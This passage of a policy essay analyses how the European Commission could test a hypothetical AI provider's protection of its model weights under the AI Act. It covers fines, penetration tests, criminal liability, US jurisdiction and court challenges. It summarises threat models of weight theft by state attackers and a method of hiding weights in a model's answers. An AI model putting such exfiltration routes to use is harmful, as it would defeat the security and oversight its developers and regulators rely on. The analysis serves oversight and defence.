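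To learn that, the Commission would need a simulated attack on the live systems, with the logs left on even though it has the power to have them disabled. The testers could keep a sealed record of their actions, and a couple of senior people at Tarn could later compare it with what the analysts had noticed. Tarn refuses, and the Commission doesn't insist.

The experts report in early September, eight months after the first request. They had told Tarn about the build server in June, because it would have been irresponsible to leave it open just to keep the case file tidy. They also leave their attack code out of the electronic version of the report, because it can easily be mistaken for malware. Under the implementing regulation, a document sent to the Commission counts as never received if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats".

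### Measures, and a ceiling of €600 million

By September Tarn has cut the number of accounts to 35 and rebuilt the build server. The Commission could treat the matter as closed, or it could ask for mitigation measures under Article 93(1)(b). To do that, it would have to argue that a thief could have done large-scale harm with Tarn's model. Tarn can avoid this argument by offering to keep the number of accounts low and to pay for a new test every year. Under Article 93, the Commission may make such commitments binding if they address a systemic risk, and then declare that there are no further grounds for action.

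It can also fine Tarn for having had inadequate security. For a company of Tarn's size, the ceiling is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

Higher figures in the press, such as the Financial Express's upper figure of 7% of turnover, concern other parts of the Act and don't apply to model providers. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, so a fine near €600 million would be hard to justify for a weakness that Tarn repaired quickly and that nobody is known to have exploited. The Commission must also take account of any commitments.

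The Commission would first send Tarn its preliminary findings. Tarn could see the file and would have at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the end of the infringement to act. A request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

### Five tests side by side

The replica was a compromise between what the Commission could order and what the experts wanted to know. The other tests involve the same compromise.

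| Test | Legal footing | Whose consent | Risk of damage | What the result proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the model through its API | Firm, since Article 92(3) names APIs | The provider must give access; the cloud company normally has no say | Low | Whether outsiders can get past the safeguards or draw secrets out of the model's answers. Nothing about who can copy the files |
| Source-code review | Firm for code that belongs to the model, weaker for general company software | The provider must give access; owners of licensed code may object | None to running systems, but trade secrets could leak | Whether the code has flaws, if the provider really runs that version |
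| Configuration review of weight storage | Reasonable but untested in court | The provider for its own settings; the cloud company for the rest | Low with a read-only account | Who could read the weights that week. Not whether an intruder could take over one of those accounts |
| Penetration test of a replica | Doubtful as an order, sound by agreement | Whoever rents the replica, within the cloud company's rules | Low if the replica is properly isolated | A break-in shows that the design is weak. A failed attack shows less, because the live systems may differ |
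| Simulated attack on live systems | Very weak without agreement | The provider and the cloud company, and sometimes other suppliers | High: outages, exposed customer data, a backdoor left behind | Whether this team could steal a dummy file in the time allowed, and whether anyone noticed |

A configuration review probably gives the Commission the most information for the least legal risk. In Tarn's case, the review found the build server, and the penetration test mostly confirmed that the problem was as bad as it looked. Sometimes, though, a penetration test is needed to reveal how serious a flaw is. The government testers of ChatGPT Agent at first thought the flaws were harmless, and learned otherwise only by carrying out an attack.

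### The cloud company and the criminal law

Tarn rents its storage, so it can only let testers attack what it has set up there. Large cloud companies generally allow customers to do this under published rules, which forbid anything that would slow the service or reach other customers. Only the cloud company can consent to an attack on the software that separates Tarn's data from everyone else's, or on the doors of the building in Virginia.

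Without consent, the testers might be committing a crime. Under Directive 2013/40/EU, member states must punish people who intentionally get past a security measure and enter an information system "without right", at least in cases that are not minor. Access is without right if neither the owner nor another right holder has authorised it and national law doesn't permit it. Tarn should count as a right holder for the part it rents, so its written permission would protect the testers there. A recital in the directive also gives people assigned by a company to test its security as an example of those who lack criminal intent.

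If a tester relied on the Commission's decision instead of Tarn's signature, their defence in a criminal trial would depend on the most contested reading of Article 92. A lawyer could argue that the access is lawful because the EU decision is binding.

American law is the bigger problem, as the servers are in Virginia. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Its exception for lawfully authorised investigations covers only American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. The US Department of Justice has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy isn't a legal defence, and it wouldn't stop the cloud company from suing, so no sensible security firm would start work with only a letter from the Commission.

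### Orders across the Atlantic

The Act applies to Tarn even though it is based in California. Collecting a fine there would be hard, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. The Commission would have to look for assets in Europe, such as those of Tarn's Irish subsidiary. Its stronger threat is to restrict the model on the EU market, which it can do without an American court.

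The US government might also forbid Tarn to comply. Negotiations over ENISA's access to Anthropic's Mythos model lasted more than three months, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The talks became harder when the White House restricted foreign access to the model. ENISA eventually got access to Mythos 5, but not to the newer Mythos 5.1. The US government would probably be even more worried about foreigners examining how a company guards its weights. If an American order prevented Tarn from giving access, the Commission would struggle to show that Tarn had refused intentionally or negligently, which it must do before imposing a fine.

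Officials also can't simply go to Virginia. The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a limited power of inspection. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* ties it to the office's supervision of certain AI systems, mainly those that a provider builds on its own model. Officials may enter business premises "located in the Union", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. They may also interview people, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists this power for AI systems and not for models.

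Tarn's chatbot is such a system, so the AI Office could inspect the Dublin office to investigate the chatbot, but it couldn't use that visit as a pretext to look into the weight storage. In competition cases, EU courts hold the Commission to the stated subject of an inspection. They would probably do the same here, since Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes a Council draft of these powers as comparable to competition law.

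Article 75a also strengthens the narrow reading of Article 92. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they added a detailed power to inspect AI systems but left the power to evaluate models unchanged. The Commission can answer that the amendments had other aims, but this omission is harder to dismiss than the one in 2024, when legislators wrote the chapter on models in a hurry.

### The people available in Brussels

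The unit that supervises the most advanced models had 37 officials when the enforcement powers took effect, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico. It had struggled to hire and had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office as a whole was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may include some of the same people.

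These officials have to cover biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, for American, Chinese and European developers. A review like Tarn's might occupy three of them for half a year, mostly with letters, hearings and confidentiality claims. One or two such reviews a year are feasible. A threat-led test like those banks undergo would take far more effort, and the AI Office has no publicly known experience of running one.

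Most of the outside help the Commission has sought is also for other kinds of work. Its tender for technical assistance included work on the safety and security of AI agents, which is useful for studying an escape from a sandbox but less so for tracing permissions through a cloud account. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, tests the institutions' own systems and could perhaps lend some people. It might be the easiest source of testers without commercial ties to AI developers, but its staff already work full time for the institutions.

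### Why a clean result proves little about states

Suppose instead that the four testers had found nothing. Tarn would want to announce that an independent evaluation had confirmed that its weights were secure, but this would be true only for attackers roughly as capable as the testers.

In the RAND report, Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five groups by resources. The middle group is close to the outside attackers that the Code of Practice sets as a minimum. The fourth group covers ordinary operations by leading state agencies, each with about 100 people working for a year, $10 million and the state's help. The top group has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

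Tarn's testers worked for 4 × 4 = 16 person-weeks. An operation in the fourth group takes about 100 × 52 = 5,200, or 325 times as many. Even that understates the gap, because a state may already own unpublished flaws in the cloud company's software, and can read other people's communications. (Headcount may also be a worse guide than it was in 2024, now that hundreds of AI agents have taken part in one real intrusion.)

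The testers also tried only some of the 38 kinds of attack in the report, which include bribing and blackmailing employees, placing a spy among job applicants, tampering with equipment before delivery, and armed break-ins. Lawful testers can imitate a few of these, for instance by sending a fake job applicant, but they can't threaten an engineer's family. They can try almost none of them on a replica, because it has no staff and no building.

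New ways to steal weights also keep emerging. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect an intruder who controls the servers that run a model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers to customers. A test in which someone tries to copy a dummy file out of storage would miss this kind of theft.

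A clean result is still useful because it suggests that ordinary criminals, who outnumber spies, are less likely to steal the weights. But if the Commission thinks that "adequate" protection of Tarn's model includes protection against states, no test it could realistically order would show whether the protection is adequate. It would have to rely more on examining the design, for example whether the weights ever leave a small, isolated network.

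### How Tarn could resist

Tarn's easiest option is to offer a substitute for the compulsory test. At the structured dialogue in March, Tarn proposes to pay for a new outside test that includes the weight storage, with the full report going to both Tarn and the Commission. The Commission would be wise to take this offer seriously, because a compulsory test is harder to defend as proportionate when a less intrusive measure would work equally well.

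The weakness of the offer is that Tarn might delay the test or quietly narrow its scope. The power to make commitments binding may not help, because Article 93(3) concerns commitments to reduce a systemic risk, made in the dialogue before a request for measures, whereas Tarn is offering to run a test before a request for access. The AI Office could accept the offer with a fixed date and prepare the access decision in the meantime.

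Objecting to the experts is unlikely to achieve much, because the standard of proof is high and the Commission doesn't have to end an appointment even if Tarn meets it. The clause on objections mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4 of the article, when the right to make them is in paragraph 5, but a court would surely overlook the mistake. The text doesn't suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection, although an expert with an undisclosed contract could spoil the evidence later.

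Tarn could also refuse access and wait for the fine. The ceiling is €600 million, but the penalty clause is narrowly worded, so refusing is less reckless than that ceiling suggests, as long as Tarn opens its API and source code. If Tarn challenged a fine, though, the Court of Justice could increase it. Refusal is riskier for a company that is hiding poor security, because the Commission can still fine it for that on the basis of its own contradictory answers. The Commission could also order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, if it had prima facie evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage.

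A cautious company would go to court first. Tarn has two months, plus ten days for distance, to ask the General Court to annul the access decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission might object that the decision is only a preparatory step, but that objection seems unlikely to succeed because the provider must comply or face a fine.

Bringing the case doesn't suspend the decision. To have it suspended, Tarn must show that its case is arguable on its face and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and the judge weighs this against the public interest. It is hard to see how a read-only review in Dublin would cause irreparable harm. Tarn could argue this more easily against an order to hand over a copy of the weights or to tolerate an attack on live servers, because nobody can undo a leak.

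*Meta v Commission* (T-451/20) gives an idea of how this might go. In May 2020, during a competition investigation, the Commission ordered Meta to produce all internal documents that matched a long list of search terms, and threatened a penalty of €8 million a day. Meta objected that common phrases such as "big question" would bring in a lot of irrelevant and private material. In October 2020 the President of the General Court suspended part of the order until the Commission had a safe way to handle documents with sensitive personal data. The Commission set up a virtual data room, where a few officials could look at those documents with Meta's lawyers present before any were added to the file.

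Meta then lost the main case in May 2023. The General Court asked whether the Commission could reasonably have supposed, when it made the request, that the documents would help it establish an infringement. Meta had challenged only some of the search terms in detail, and the court did not accept that this discredited the rest. Meta appealed, so the court's reasoning may not be final.

A general complaint from Tarn that the order is excessive would probably fail. Tarn would do better to pick out particular items, such as the network settings of systems that never touch the weights, and explain why the Commission doesn't need them. It might more easily win a safeguard, such as letting the experts see account names only in coded form, than an annulment. The comparison with Meta's case is imperfect, because competition law expressly limits the Commission to "necessary" information, whereas the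 implementing regulation uses "appropriate", and Meta only had to produce documents. A judge would probably demand stronger reasons before letting outsiders into the systems that guard a company's most valuable files, and much stronger ones before letting them attack those systems.

Three years passed between the order to Meta and the judgment, so unless Tarn obtained a suspension, the test would be over long before Tarn won its challenge. The challenge could still be worth continuing, because in competition cases the Commission can't use documents it obtained under an inspection decision that the courts later annul. The same rule would presumably keep the experts' report out of the case against Tarn, but not Tarn's own letter with the 400 accounts.
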